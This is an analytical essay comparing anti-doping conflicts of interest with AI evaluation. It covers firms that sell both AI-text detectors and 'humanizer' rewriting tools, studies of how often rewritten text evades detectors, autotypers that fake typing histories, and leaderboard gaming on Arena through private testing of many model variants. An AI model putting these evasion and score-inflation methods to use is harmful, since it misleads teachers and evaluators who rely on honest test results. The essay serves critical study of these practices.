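# What anti-doping history teaches about AI evaluation when the same market also sells evasion

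## What does it mean for a market to sell both tests and evasion?

Anti-doping is the system of rules, sample collection and laboratory analysis that sports bodies use to try to establish whether athletes have used banned drugs or methods. In AI evaluation, a newer practice, people test an AI model to learn what it can do or tends to do before they decide whether to release, buy or restrict it. Neither is much use unless outsiders can trust the results. Both also create demand for evasion, because some of those who face a test would pay to pass it undeservedly. The people best placed to help them are often the people who run the test.

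The drug-testing laboratory in Moscow both tested athletes and helped them evade detection. It was accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the anti-doping rules. *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016), which WADA commissioned, found that the laboratory protected doped Russian athletes by reporting positive samples as negative on a deputy minister's orders. The software case is milder and open. Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, sells AI writing help and a tool that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and in June 2026 it agreed to buy GPTZero, which specializes in such tools. The Next Web's article on the deal, *A Princeton grad’s $30M AI detector is selling to Superhuman*, described the buyer as sitting "on both sides of the trade".

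In both cases, a single organisation has an interest in the test and in somebody getting past it. The comparison is narrow, because falsifying a laboratory record is fraud and selling two writing products is not.

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, run to inform a decision about the model. *Monitoring* means continuing to check an AI system, or text and other output, while it is in use. A *detector* is software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Grammarly's AI Detector, for example, splits a text into sections, compares each with patterns a model learned from hundreds of thousands of human and AI texts, and returns a percentage. The company concedes that no detector can determine conclusively whether AI wrote a text. A *rewriting tool*, which sellers often call a "humanizer", makes AI-written text look human-written. An *evasion service* is any product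 or help sold to let the buyer pass a test without having the property the test is meant to establish.

### Three arrangements

In the simplest case, one firm sells both detectors and tools for evading them. Each product increases demand for the other: the more schools rely on detectors, the more students will pay to evade them, and the more students succeed, the more schools want a better detector. The firm earns from both, so it has a motive to keep this cycle going. It also has a motive to keep its detector good, since nobody buys a detector with a bad reputation. Which motive is stronger is an empirical question.

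Sometimes the same product serves as both a test and an evasion service, depending on who buys it. A sports body orders a urine analysis to detect doping, but an athlete who could buy the same analysis privately a week earlier would learn whether it was safe to compete. The version of WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) that applies from 1 January 2027 bars accredited laboratories from accepting samples directly from athletes or from anyone acting for them. AI detection has no such barrier. Grammarly offers its detector to writers as well as readers, so a student can see a score before the teacher does. This helps dishonest students as much as it helps honest ones who fear a false accusation.

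In the second arrangement, the tester and the party that wants a pass are separate organisations that share staff, owners or customers. Moscow fits better here than under the first heading because both sides answered to the same authority. According to McLaren, the Ministry of Sport directed the manipulation, which began after Russia's poor medal count at the 2010 Winter Olympics. A tester that depends on fees from the firms it tests also has a reason to be lenient, even if it would never sell evasion, though shared customers look more innocent than shared control.

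In the third arrangement, knowledge of the test leaks to people who want to evade it, even if no money connects testing and evasion. McLaren recounts that coaches in Russian athletics knew the "wash out" periods of various drugs, or how long each takes to leave the body, and that informed medical personnel helped them. The AI equivalent would be test questions ending up in a model's training data. WADA forbids laboratory staff to give athletes information about a test method that could help them avoid detection, but it expressly permits the publication of research results. It could hardly forbid publication, even though some knowledge will leak that way, because an athlete cannot contest a method that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

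The remedy depends on the arrangement. If Superhuman sold off its rewriting tool, the first arrangement would end for that firm, but the sale would not address a leak.

### How doping control works

Sport's main defence is to divide the work among bodies that do not answer to the athlete. WADA, the top body, was founded in 1999, and the sports movement and the world's governments fund it equally, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2020). Its central text is the World Anti-Doping Code, which a world conference first approved in 2003. The aim, according to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, is for all athletes to have the same procedures and protections whatever their sport, nationality or place of testing. WADA also accredits the laboratories, checks whether sports bodies follow the Code, and can take possession of any sample a laboratory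 holds, with or without notice.

WADA does not normally test anyone itself. A comment in its *World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), the revision that takes effect on 1 January 2027, describes the agency as "not a Testing agency". It tests only in exceptional cases, where the responsible body has heard of a problem and failed to deal with it.

Three kinds of anti-doping organisation can order a test. A national anti-doping organisation can test any athlete who competes for, lives in or is visiting its country. An international federation can test athletes in its sport anywhere. The organiser of a major event, such as the International Olympic Committee, can test those who enter it. These powers overlap, so an athlete with a friend in one organisation may still be tested by another, and the Code forbids them to obstruct one another unduly. At an event venue, though, only one organisation can test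 unless it or WADA authorises another. Athletes can be tested at any time and place, and those in the most closely watched group have to file their whereabouts in advance so that officers can find them.

In university sport, according to FISU's *Figuring out the Doping Control Process* (2024), the officer who collects the sample fills in a form with the athlete, who declares any medication or supplements from the previous seven days. The urine goes into two bottles, A and B. The laboratory never learns whose it is. Sport Integrity Australia, the national testing body, sends the sample with no identification except the number on a kit that the athlete picked.

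Laboratory analysts first screen the A sample. If something looks suspicious, they run a confirmatory analysis on the same bottle. A result is negative, positive or, very rarely, "atypical", which obliges the testing body to investigate. The laboratory enters the result in a global database called ADAMS and reports it to the organisation that ordered the test, according to Sport Integrity Australia. The athlete can then ask for an analysis of the B sample. If B does not confirm A, WADA requires the organisation to end any provisional suspension that rested on the A result.

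Only a laboratory accredited or otherwise approved by WADA can directly establish a positive finding, and the athlete has no say in which one is used. New Zealand's version of the rule, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Analysis Of Samples*, leaves the choice exclusively to the commission.

The laboratory does not decide the case either. The organisation that ordered the test normally handles it, a job the Code calls results management. It notifies the athlete, imposes a provisional suspension where the rules require one, and brings the charge. An athlete who contests the charge gets a hearing before a panel that must be impartial and independent of the organisation's operations. The Court of Arbitration for Sport hears appeals.

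The athlete chooses neither the time of the test nor the analyst, and the analyst does not know whose sample it is. In principle, this rules out most ways of buying a result. The weaker point is the organisation between them, which both orders tests and prosecutes violations. It may be the athlete's own federation or national agency, and either could have reasons to prefer few doping cases. Anonymity also depends on the people who hold the names keeping them secret. In Moscow, someone added the athlete's name before the result went to the ministry.

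### Catch rate, false positives and credibility

Two numbers describe how well a test separates violations from innocent cases. The *catch rate*, or sensitivity, is the share of violations that the test detects. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. They are for 1,000 cases, including 100 violations, and a test with a catch rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

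| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violation | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| All cases | 69 | 931 | 1,000 |

An outsider who knew only the totals would put the chance that a given case is a violation at 10% before the test and at 40 out of 931, or about 4%, after a pass. A pass is therefore some evidence of innocence, though less than many people would guess. A flag is much stronger evidence of a violation, but 9 of the 69 flagged cases (13%) are innocent, even though the false-positive rate sounds negligible.

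A detector's false-positive rate and the share of AI text it misses each mean little without the other. GPTZero says its false-positive rate is below 1% across 20 languages, The Next Web reports, but a detector that labeled every text as human would have a false-positive rate of zero. The same article says researchers keep finding popular detectors that miss a large share of AI text.

Suppose that the 40 violators who passed had all bought an evasion service, and that the 60 who were caught had not. The table stays the same, but the test now catches every violator who didn't buy the service and none who did. If the others hear about the service and all 100 violators buy it, the test flags only the 9 innocent cases. There are then 991 passes, 100 of them violations. An outsider who put the chance of a violation at 10% before the test would still put it at about 10% after seeing a pass, so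 the pass provides no reassurance.

This is why "credible" needs a stricter meaning than "accurate on average". A pass is *credible* if it should change an informed outsider's belief about the tested party, even when that party wanted to pass dishonestly. "Informed" means that the outsider knows how the test works in general, who paid for it and what help was for sale. The arithmetic behind the definition is short. A pass multiplies the odds that the case is a violation by

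(1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate),

where the catch rate is the one that holds against people who are trying to get through. In the table as it first stood the factor is 0.40 ÷ 0.99, or roughly 0.4, so the odds fall by more than half. With every violator using the service it is 1 ÷ 0.99, slightly above one, and the pass is no evidence of innocence at all.

So if a laboratory or detector company measured its published catch rate on people who made no effort to hide, that rate is the wrong number for this purpose, however careful the measurement. The definition also covers corrupt testers. A laboratory that turns positives into negatives for chosen athletes has a catch rate of zero for those athletes, even if its chemistry is excellent.

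### Improvement, preparation and evasion

A better result after outside help can be honest, but only if the thing the test should measure has changed too.

Legitimate improvement changes what the test is meant to measure. An athlete who learns that a supplement contains a banned substance, and stops taking it, will pass because there is nothing to find. A developer that trains a model on better material until it writes better programs of every kind will get a higher score on a coding test, and that score will accurately reflect the model's improvement.

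*Test-specific preparation* is training or tuning that raises a score on a particular test more than it raises the ability behind it. A young American footballer can spend months rehearsing the forty-yard sprint that scouts time, and improve his sprint time more than his play in games. A developer can likewise tune a model on exercises that imitate one coding test. This is the hardest of the three to police because it usually brings some real improvement and often breaks no rule. A practical check is to use a fresh set of problems, on which real improvement should mostly remain and the gain from rehearsal should shrink.

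Evasion lets a buyer pass a test without having the property that passing is meant to show. The standard example in sport is the *designer drug*, a substance made or chosen because existing tests do not cover it, so a doped athlete's sample comes back negative. The AI example is a student who runs an AI-written essay through a rewriting tool before handing it in at a school that forbids such essays.

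Sellers can blur this last category, sometimes sincerely. Grammarly says on the page for its rewriting tool, *Humanize AI*, that the tool "does not aim to bypass detection". It adds that the rewritten text may lose features that detectors commonly flag, and that disguising AI use where the rules restrict it could amount to cheating. It suggests the tool to a range of users, from marketers to students. For a marketer who faces no test, the tool is a style editor, but for a student it can be an evasion service, whatever the company intended. The seller's aim matters a good deal for assigning blame but very little to a teacher reading the detector's score, because the catch rate drops by the same amount either way.

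## Can a company that sells AI-text detection also sell ways to avoid it?

At least two well-known companies, Superhuman and Originality.ai, already offer both AI-text detection and ways to avoid it. There is no good public evidence that either company limits its detector to protect its rewriting tool. But outsiders can measure how well detectors detect AI text that has been rewritten, and they can work out when a company that owns both products would gain by leaving a weakness unfixed.

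### The GPTZero deal

Superhuman is much larger than GPTZero. Its Grammarly product brings in more than $700 million a year, about a third of it from education, The Next Web reports. GPTZero had 30 employees and $30 million in annual recurring revenue when the companies announced the deal on 23 June 2026. They did not disclose the price. The data firm PitchBook valued GPTZero at more than $88 million, but *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a source who said the deal returned at least ten times the $13.5 million GPTZero had raised. By October, GPTZero had more than 20 million registered users, and its founders, Edward Tian and Alex Cui, were leading a combined "authenticity" team at Superhuman.

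Superhuman already had a detector but argued for adding another because each trains on different data and picks up different signals, so two give a fuller picture than one. That is plausible, but a second detector helps less than this suggests. Suppose two detectors each catch 60% of AI texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones, and their errors are independent. If a school flags a text when either detector does, the catch rate rises to 84%, but the false-positive rate doubles to about 2%. If it requires both to flag the text, the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, but the catch rate drops to 36%. Errors on rewritten text are probably not independent, since rewriting tools are designed to evade every detector at once.

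GPTZero's stated reasons were more commercial. It wanted resources and access to Superhuman's millions of email users, because its own customers kept asking for detection in their inboxes.

Others besides The Next Web objected to the conflict of interest. Tech Brew's *The AI writing loop is eating itself* used the label "double agent". Superhuman's own head of education, Jenny Maxwell, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end" in *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. In the same article, George Cusack, who directs AI initiatives at Carleton College, objected more to apps that call themselves "help" than to those that openly advertise cheating.

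### Which companies offer both

Grammarly's rewriting tool, Humanizer, comes with free and paid accounts, and Grammarly for Education users can open it in the company's document editor, according to the *Humanizer user guide*. If an institution has enabled that editor, the tool is on by default, though administrators can turn it off. A university could therefore pay the same company for software that rewrites students' AI text and software that looks for it. Grammarly's *Make AI text sound natural with Humanizer* suggests using the tool alongside features that show where a text came from.

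Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited*, written after staff tried the product, reports that the humanizer and the older paraphrasing tool do essentially the same thing, and that the paraphraser even has an option called "humanize". This overlap complicates any ban on detector companies selling rewriting tools, because a company could drop the word "humanize" and keep the function.

Originality.ai's *Free AI Humanizer* openly advertises a tool that the company says can "bypass other AI detectors" but not its own. It also tells users to check whether their assignment or contract allows AI. Since the tool is free and the company sells detection, the tool looks like a way to advertise the detector by making competitors' products less useful.

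GPTZero has also sold more than detection. The Next Web's *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection was never the point* reports that GPTZero can write a full paper, with citations, in seconds.

In China, students talk about a thesis's "AI rate", the share of it that a detector attributes to AI. DoNews' *用AI检测AIGC率，靠谱吗？* ("Is it reliable to check the AI rate with AI?", 2026) describes students who run a finished thesis through a detector, deliberately worsen the prose, and check again until the rate is low enough to submit. Tutorials on lowering the rate spread on social media before graduation. One student complained that the result would pass the detector but not the supervisor. The article names no checking platform that also sells ways to lower the rate, so it is evidence that students check their theses before submitting and want to evade detection, but not that the same company sells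 both services.

### How often does rewritten text get through?

The Star reports that students pay $10 to $20 a month for premium tools. How well these tools work depends mostly on which detector the teacher uses.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports the most useful independent test. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from novels, news articles, blogs, résumés and two kinds of review. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and at about the same length. The researchers ran all the texts through three commercial detectors (GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram) and RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on the output of a much older AI model. They then put every AI passage through StealthGPT, a commercial rewriting tool, on its default setting, and ran the detectors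 again.

A detector returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which text is flagged. For their main comparison, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated human from AI text in their own sample, which makes every detector look somewhat more accurate than it is. The ranges below span genres and, for AI text, also the four models.

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed | Rewritten AI text missed |
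| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2% | 0–4% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0–51% | 15–95% |

The three commercial products performed similarly on untouched AI text but very differently on rewritten text. Text rewritten with StealthGPT got past GPTZero more than half the time but almost never got past Pangram. The test used only one rewriting tool and no student essays, and both detectors and rewriting tools have changed since.

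Jabarian and Imas also propose that institutions compare detectors using a *policy cap*, the highest false-positive rate the institution will tolerate, say 0.5%. The institution sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap on a relevant sample, then compares how much AI text each one misses. At a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of the unrewritten AI text from any of the four models, while Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of it, because its false-positive rate stayed at 0.71% at almost any threshold and it could get under 0.5% only by flagging nothing. With the cap at 1%, GPTZero missed no more than 3%.

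GPTZero objected that the researchers had used its software's average over sentences instead of its probability for the whole document. It reran the test with a newer version of its model and reported one false positive and 52 missed AI texts, compared with one and 85 for Pangram. The objection seems fair regarding the thresholds. But the rerun covers only unaltered AI text, on which GPTZero had already done well, and includes no results for the rewritten passages.

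*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) uses student essays and grades 19 rewriting and paraphrasing tools by the quality of their output. All three researchers worked for Pangram and had a competing product to promote. Grammarly, QuillBot and StealthGPT were in the top group, while some of the worst tools inserted invented citations or strings of question marks. An AI model asked to pick the more fluent text preferred the rewritten version to the original 26% of the time for the best tools and under 3% for the worst, so buyers usually give up some quality.

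In return they get a much better chance of passing, at least against some detectors. At its default threshold, GPTZero caught 95.6% of AI essays before rewriting and 34.5% afterwards, with a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. By the odds formula, a pass from GPTZero multiplies the odds that AI wrote the essay by about 0.04 if nobody rewrites and by about 0.66 if every cheat does, so a teacher learns rather little from a pass in the second case.

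Masrour and colleagues also trained two versions of their own detector. The version trained without rewritten text caught 73% of it and wrongly flagged 0.27% of human essays. Adding rewritten examples to the training data raised the catch rate to 97.5%, but it also raised the false-positive rate to 3.4%, which means 34 false accusations per 1,000 honest students instead of about three. Pangram's commercial product did far better on both measures in Jabarian and Imas's later test, so the trade-off may have eased, or student essays may be harder to classify.

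Paraphrasing can also defeat watermarks, the hidden statistical patterns that an AI developer builds into its model's output. When Masrour and colleagues tested Google's watermark, SynthID, with the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, paraphrasing cut the share of watermarked texts detected from 88% to 5%.

Tests from 2026 do not settle how well current detectors handle current rewriting tools. GPTZero reported that it outperformed Pangram 3.2 on paraphrased text, but it has a commercial interest in that result. The Next Web reports that University of Florida researchers tested five popular detectors and found that they missed up to 99.6% of AI text. Requarth (2026) originally argued in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that detectors were fit only for studying trends across many texts, but after consulting independent computer scientists, he added a correction that Pangram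 is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, even short passages.

### Would an owner of both improve its detector?

A rewriting tool's value to a student is roughly the chance that the teacher checks for AI text times how much the tool lowers the detector's catch rate. By *DAMAGE*'s figures, the tools lower that rate by 61 percentage points for GPTZero and by under three for Pangram's model. Rewriting tools therefore sell best where detectors are widely used, good at catching unaltered AI text, and bad at catching rewritten text.

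Suppose that a detector could be made better at catching rewritten text at no cost, and that this would bring in $2 million in detector subscriptions but destroy $3 million in rewriting sales. A firm that sells only detection would make the improvement, but a firm that also makes all the rewriting sales would lose $1 million overall, so it would not. The second firm could leave the improvement unmade simply by giving other projects priority, without anyone sabotaging the detector.

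Whether the improvement pays depends on the firm's share of the lost rewriting sales. If its share is only a fifth, it loses $0.6 million and gains $2 million. It would break even at two-thirds. The rewriting market is crowded, which suggests that most firms' shares are well below that.

But Superhuman's size may give it a reason not to improve detection. One percent of Grammarly's revenue is $7 million, almost a quarter of GPTZero's annual revenue. If better detection drove away even a small fraction of Grammarly's writing customers, the loss could exceed any plausible gain in detector subscriptions. Nobody outside the company knows how many would leave. Most people presumably don't buy a grammar checker to cheat, and Maxwell puts cheating at about 10% of student AI use.

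Competition weakens the joint owner's incentive to hold back improvements to its detector. If a rival's detector would catch the rewritten text anyway, the joint owner loses the $3 million either way, so it might as well improve its own detector and collect the subscriptions. With the figures above, and assuming the joint owner makes all the rewriting sales, improving the detector is worthwhile once the chance that a rival does so first exceeds one in three. Rivals do seem to be trying to catch rewritten text. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, added a feature for spotting it in 2025, according to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025). Pangram's *Grammarly Uses AI to Write for Students* tells teachers that its detector will identify when students rely on Grammarly for more than simple editing.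 DoNews cites an industry count of 247 detection platforms in 2026, up from about 85 in 2024.

*DAMAGE* suggests that a company can build a good detector without selling a rewriting tool, which weakens one possible defense of joint ownership. The researchers got their examples of rewritten text through basic one-month subscriptions to other companies' tools, and such text made up less than 1% of the final training set. They also built a rewriting tool aimed specifically at their detector, which still caught 93% of the tool's output.

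Competition disciplines a seller only if buyers can tell a good detector from a bad one, so I think the model's pessimistic conclusion is more convincing than the number of rivals suggests.

Teachers normally never find out when they miss an AI-written essay, but they hear about it at once when they wrongly accuse a student. False positives therefore damage a detector's reputation much more than misses do, and a detector that is weak on rewritten text can stay well regarded for years.

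Published tests help buyers less than they should, because their results conflict enough that a school can find a study to support almost any purchase. Jabarian and Imas ranked Pangram ahead of GPTZero, and GPTZero used the same texts to reach the opposite ranking. *Assessing GPTZero's Accuracy in Identifying AI vs. Human-Written Essays* (Dik and Dik, 2025) found GPTZero effective on purely AI-generated text but unreliable at recognising human writing, nearly the opposite of the weakness Jabarian and Imas found. Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits, modelled on bank stress tests. If those audits included rewritten text, a company that owned both a detector and an evasion tool could not quietly neglect the detection of such text.

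Two facts count against the suspicion that joint ownership is already doing harm. GPTZero was bad at catching rewritten text in 2025, when it was still independent, so Superhuman's incentives cannot explain that weakness. And Superhuman's own detector, which it built while selling rewriting, ranks first on RAID, a public benchmark with more than 670,000 texts, some of them altered to fool detectors. The ranking deserves some weight, but less than Superhuman gives it. Developers can train on RAID's practice texts, as Masrour and colleagues did, and its paraphrasing and synonym tests only approximate the commercial tools that students buy. Outsiders could get better evidence by tracking how much rewritten text GPTZero misses under its new owner, especially text from Grammarly's tool.

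Detector companies would have conflicts of interest even if they were owned separately from companies that sell evasion tools. Requarth criticises Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, for using the product to accuse named journalists on social media while the company's staff co-author research on AI writing and its salespeople offer publishers a remedy. Requarth withdrew his doubts about the product's accuracy but kept this criticism. A detector company profits from alarm about AI text and from writers who fear a false accusation and pay to check their own work first.

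Students have reason to fear false accusations. Requarth recounts a calculation by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who assumed that Pangram's claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 was correct. If students hand in 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over four years and teachers check every one, 5% to 10% of students will be falsely accused at least once. With a rate of 1% and independent errors, nearly every student would be. False positives create customers for rewriting tools among people who never used AI, and a company that sells both products earns something from its detector's false positives and false negatives.

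### Records of how a text was written

The companies' best reply is that they want to move away from judging finished text. Grammarly's Authorship and GPTZero's Replay record a document as the writer produces it, in Replay's case keystroke by keystroke. Superhuman says that such tools, together with plagiarism checks, give the whole story and "not just a verdict on the finished product". If schools relied on these records, a rewriting tool would be much less useful for evading detection, because polishing the final text doesn't produce a plausible history of drafts.

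Such records can help an innocent student. According to DoNews, a professor at the University of California, Davis, failed a student named William Quarterman in 2023 after GPTZero flagged his history exam. The university dropped the accusation after Quarterman showed it the editing history of his document.

Tools that record how a document was written are less good at catching people who prepare for them. Many teachers already look at version histories, and The Star describes a market in "autotypers" that has grown in response. These programs enter AI-written text into a document gradually, so that a person appears to have typed it. One of them, Dripwriter, advertises "believable typos and fixes". Another, Duey.ai, promises that "the document looks like you wrote it". Chemists in sport similarly responded to new tests with designer drugs. Superhuman's and GPTZero's announcements give no catch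 rate for faked writing sessions, so schools cannot yet tell how much to trust a clean record. Even a genuine record shows only that somebody typed the words, and the ideas may have come from a chatbot in another window.

Records also shift the burden of proof to the student. A student who drafts on paper or objects to software that logs every keystroke has no record to show, and may look guilty for that reason alone.

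Having the recorder and the rewriting tool in one product could still help with disclosure. If Authorship logs each use of Grammarly's humanizer and the teacher sees the log, the student has disclosed the rewriting and the humanizer is no longer an evasion service. Grammarly advises using the two together, but this is only advice, so a student who wants to hide the rewriting can leave the recorder off unless the school requires it. A school that does require it has to trust Superhuman to report honestly on the use of its own tools.

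## Who profits when an AI model scores well on a test?

AI developers profit from good scores because customers and investors use published scores to compare models. Their audience is much larger than that of a student who buys a rewriting tool, who usually wants to get one essay past one teacher. Other firms profit by selling the training material that raises scores, by running the rankings in which scores appear, or, in a few cases, by doing both. They sell test-specific preparation, or data that a developer can use for it, and hardly any of them sell a fake pass.

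Developers report scores on *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and compete on *leaderboards*, which rank models publicly. Tuning a model to a popular benchmark is ordinary optimisation, and developers may do it openly. A firm that ranks its own customers has a conflict of interest, even if it never acts on it. Misconduct requires someone to break a rule or deceive people about what a score means. The public record on commercial benchmarks contains plenty of optimisation and many conflicts of interest, but very little proven misconduct.

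### Firms that supply training data and grade the result

Scale AI sells developers training data, including example answers written by people it hires. It also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on questions that Scale keeps secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) pointed out that Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models, and described two ways such a ranking could go wrong.

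A firm that sells training data has a reason to write tests that favor its clients' models, since a high rank pleases the client and advertises the data. It could do this without falsifying anything. If a client's model is good at contracts and bad at chemistry, the firm could raise the model's score by adding a few more questions about contracts.

A model can also score well without anyone having a bad motive. Annotators, who write example answers and grade models' output, differ in taste. One group may like short answers with a firm conclusion, and another may like long ones with caveats. A model trained on one group's answers learns to write the way that group likes, so it will do well when the same group grades it, even if other users would prefer a rival model.

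Bansal and Maini simulated this second effect with two imaginary data companies. GPT-4o served as the annotators at one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the other. The two models had nearly the same rating on a public leaderboard, so neither company had clearly better annotators. Each company answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and each company judged the results.

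| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

On the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 points with one judge and trailed by 81 with the other. That 88-point swing is large given that nobody leaked a question or tried to help a client.

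The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the two judges may work differently. But both percentages come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals. This difference shows that the judges disagree, but not how much each one favours the model it helped train. Claude could be responsible for the whole gap. A real company also employs many annotators, whose tastes partly cancel out. Bansal and Maini say that they did not see the effect in SEAL's actual rankings.

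One proposal is for evaluators to publish a statement of their financial interests and set up internal barriers like those banks put between departments. A barrier might keep the sales staff away from the test questions, but it would do little about shared tastes if both departments hired the same annotators.

Scale's conflict of interest grew in June 2025, when Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale also ranked Meta's models, so from then on anyone reading its rankings would need to know who owned the company as well as who its customers were.

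### A leaderboard paid by the companies it ranks

The best-known leaderboard belongs to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength πᵢ and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ). A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one. On the usual scale, a model with a 15-point lead over another wins about 52% of the votes between them.

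Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in April 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that September. Eight months later, these sales were bringing in $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026. A press release about an earlier funding round, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that use Arena's evaluations to improve their models. Arena's public rankings include all three developers.

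Arena neither charges nor pays the visitors who vote. It charges developers by the number of comparisons they order, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* by the investor-research firm Sacra. Sacra reports that a smaller competitor, Design Arena, also gets most of its revenue from private evaluations and preference data for AI developers. Another competitor, Yupp, attracted 1.3 million users and some paying AI labs but closed in March 2026 because it couldn't find enough demand, according to *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), a report on Arena's revenue by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. A popular free ranking evidently makes money only if the ranked companies, or firms choosing between them, buy something.

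Like a detector company, Arena has a reputation to protect. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that, when announcing the October funding, Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI in real use. Arena also introduced an alignment ranking, covering behaviour such as taking actions the user didn't ask for and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top. There is no public evidence that payments affected this or any other Arena ranking.

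However, developers can use what Arena sells to prepare. They can learn which answers voters dislike before releasing a model, much as some athletes have had private tests before leaving for a competition. This can produce a better model, or just one that is better at winning votes on Arena.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed criticism of Arena, examined about two million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena did not yet sell evaluations during that period, so the paid service can't explain what the paper found. The paper discloses that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

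"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that some providers tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and published only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 such variants in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 active between January and March. The researchers found no such variants from academic labs.

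Access to data was uneven too. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all test requests and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of votes on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. Developers that run their own models can keep every request Arena sends them and train on it later.

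Publishing the best of many scores would inflate a rating even if all the variants were equally good. Suppose ten variants each have a true rating of 1,200 points, and the errors in their measured scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single variant's score would be right on average. But the chance that all ten score below 1,200 is ½ to the tenth power, or less than one in a thousand, so the best score would nearly always be too high. On average, it would be about 15 points too high.

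| Equal variants tested | Average inflation of the best score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few extra variants cause most of the inflation, so a limit of ten would prevent less of it than one might expect. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of three at a time, with every score published.

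In practice, variants differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. If the true scores of the ten variants also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would look about 22 points better than the average variant, with about 11 points from real improvement and 11 from luck. Even the real part only shows that the variant is better at pleasing Arena's voters, which may not matter to anyone else.

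Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

### Arena's reply and what it changed

Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. This is correct, but it hardly answers the complaint, because a provider that can submit twice and publish once can pick the luckier result. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies noise of roughly 10 points, as in the table above.

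Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Those gains require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points in the variants' scores, so the simulations must have used different assumptions. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is consistent with equally good variants and noise of about 5 points. It added that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If Arena pools old and new votes, the bias halves once there are as many new votes as old ones, and falls to a tenth once there are nine times as many. The bias is therefore largest in the first days after a release, when most people look at the ranking.

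The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Arena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two or three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But it promised to say explicitly in future that providers could test several variants, which suggests that the old policy was unclear about this. Providers who knew to ask had an advantage, even if no one intended it.

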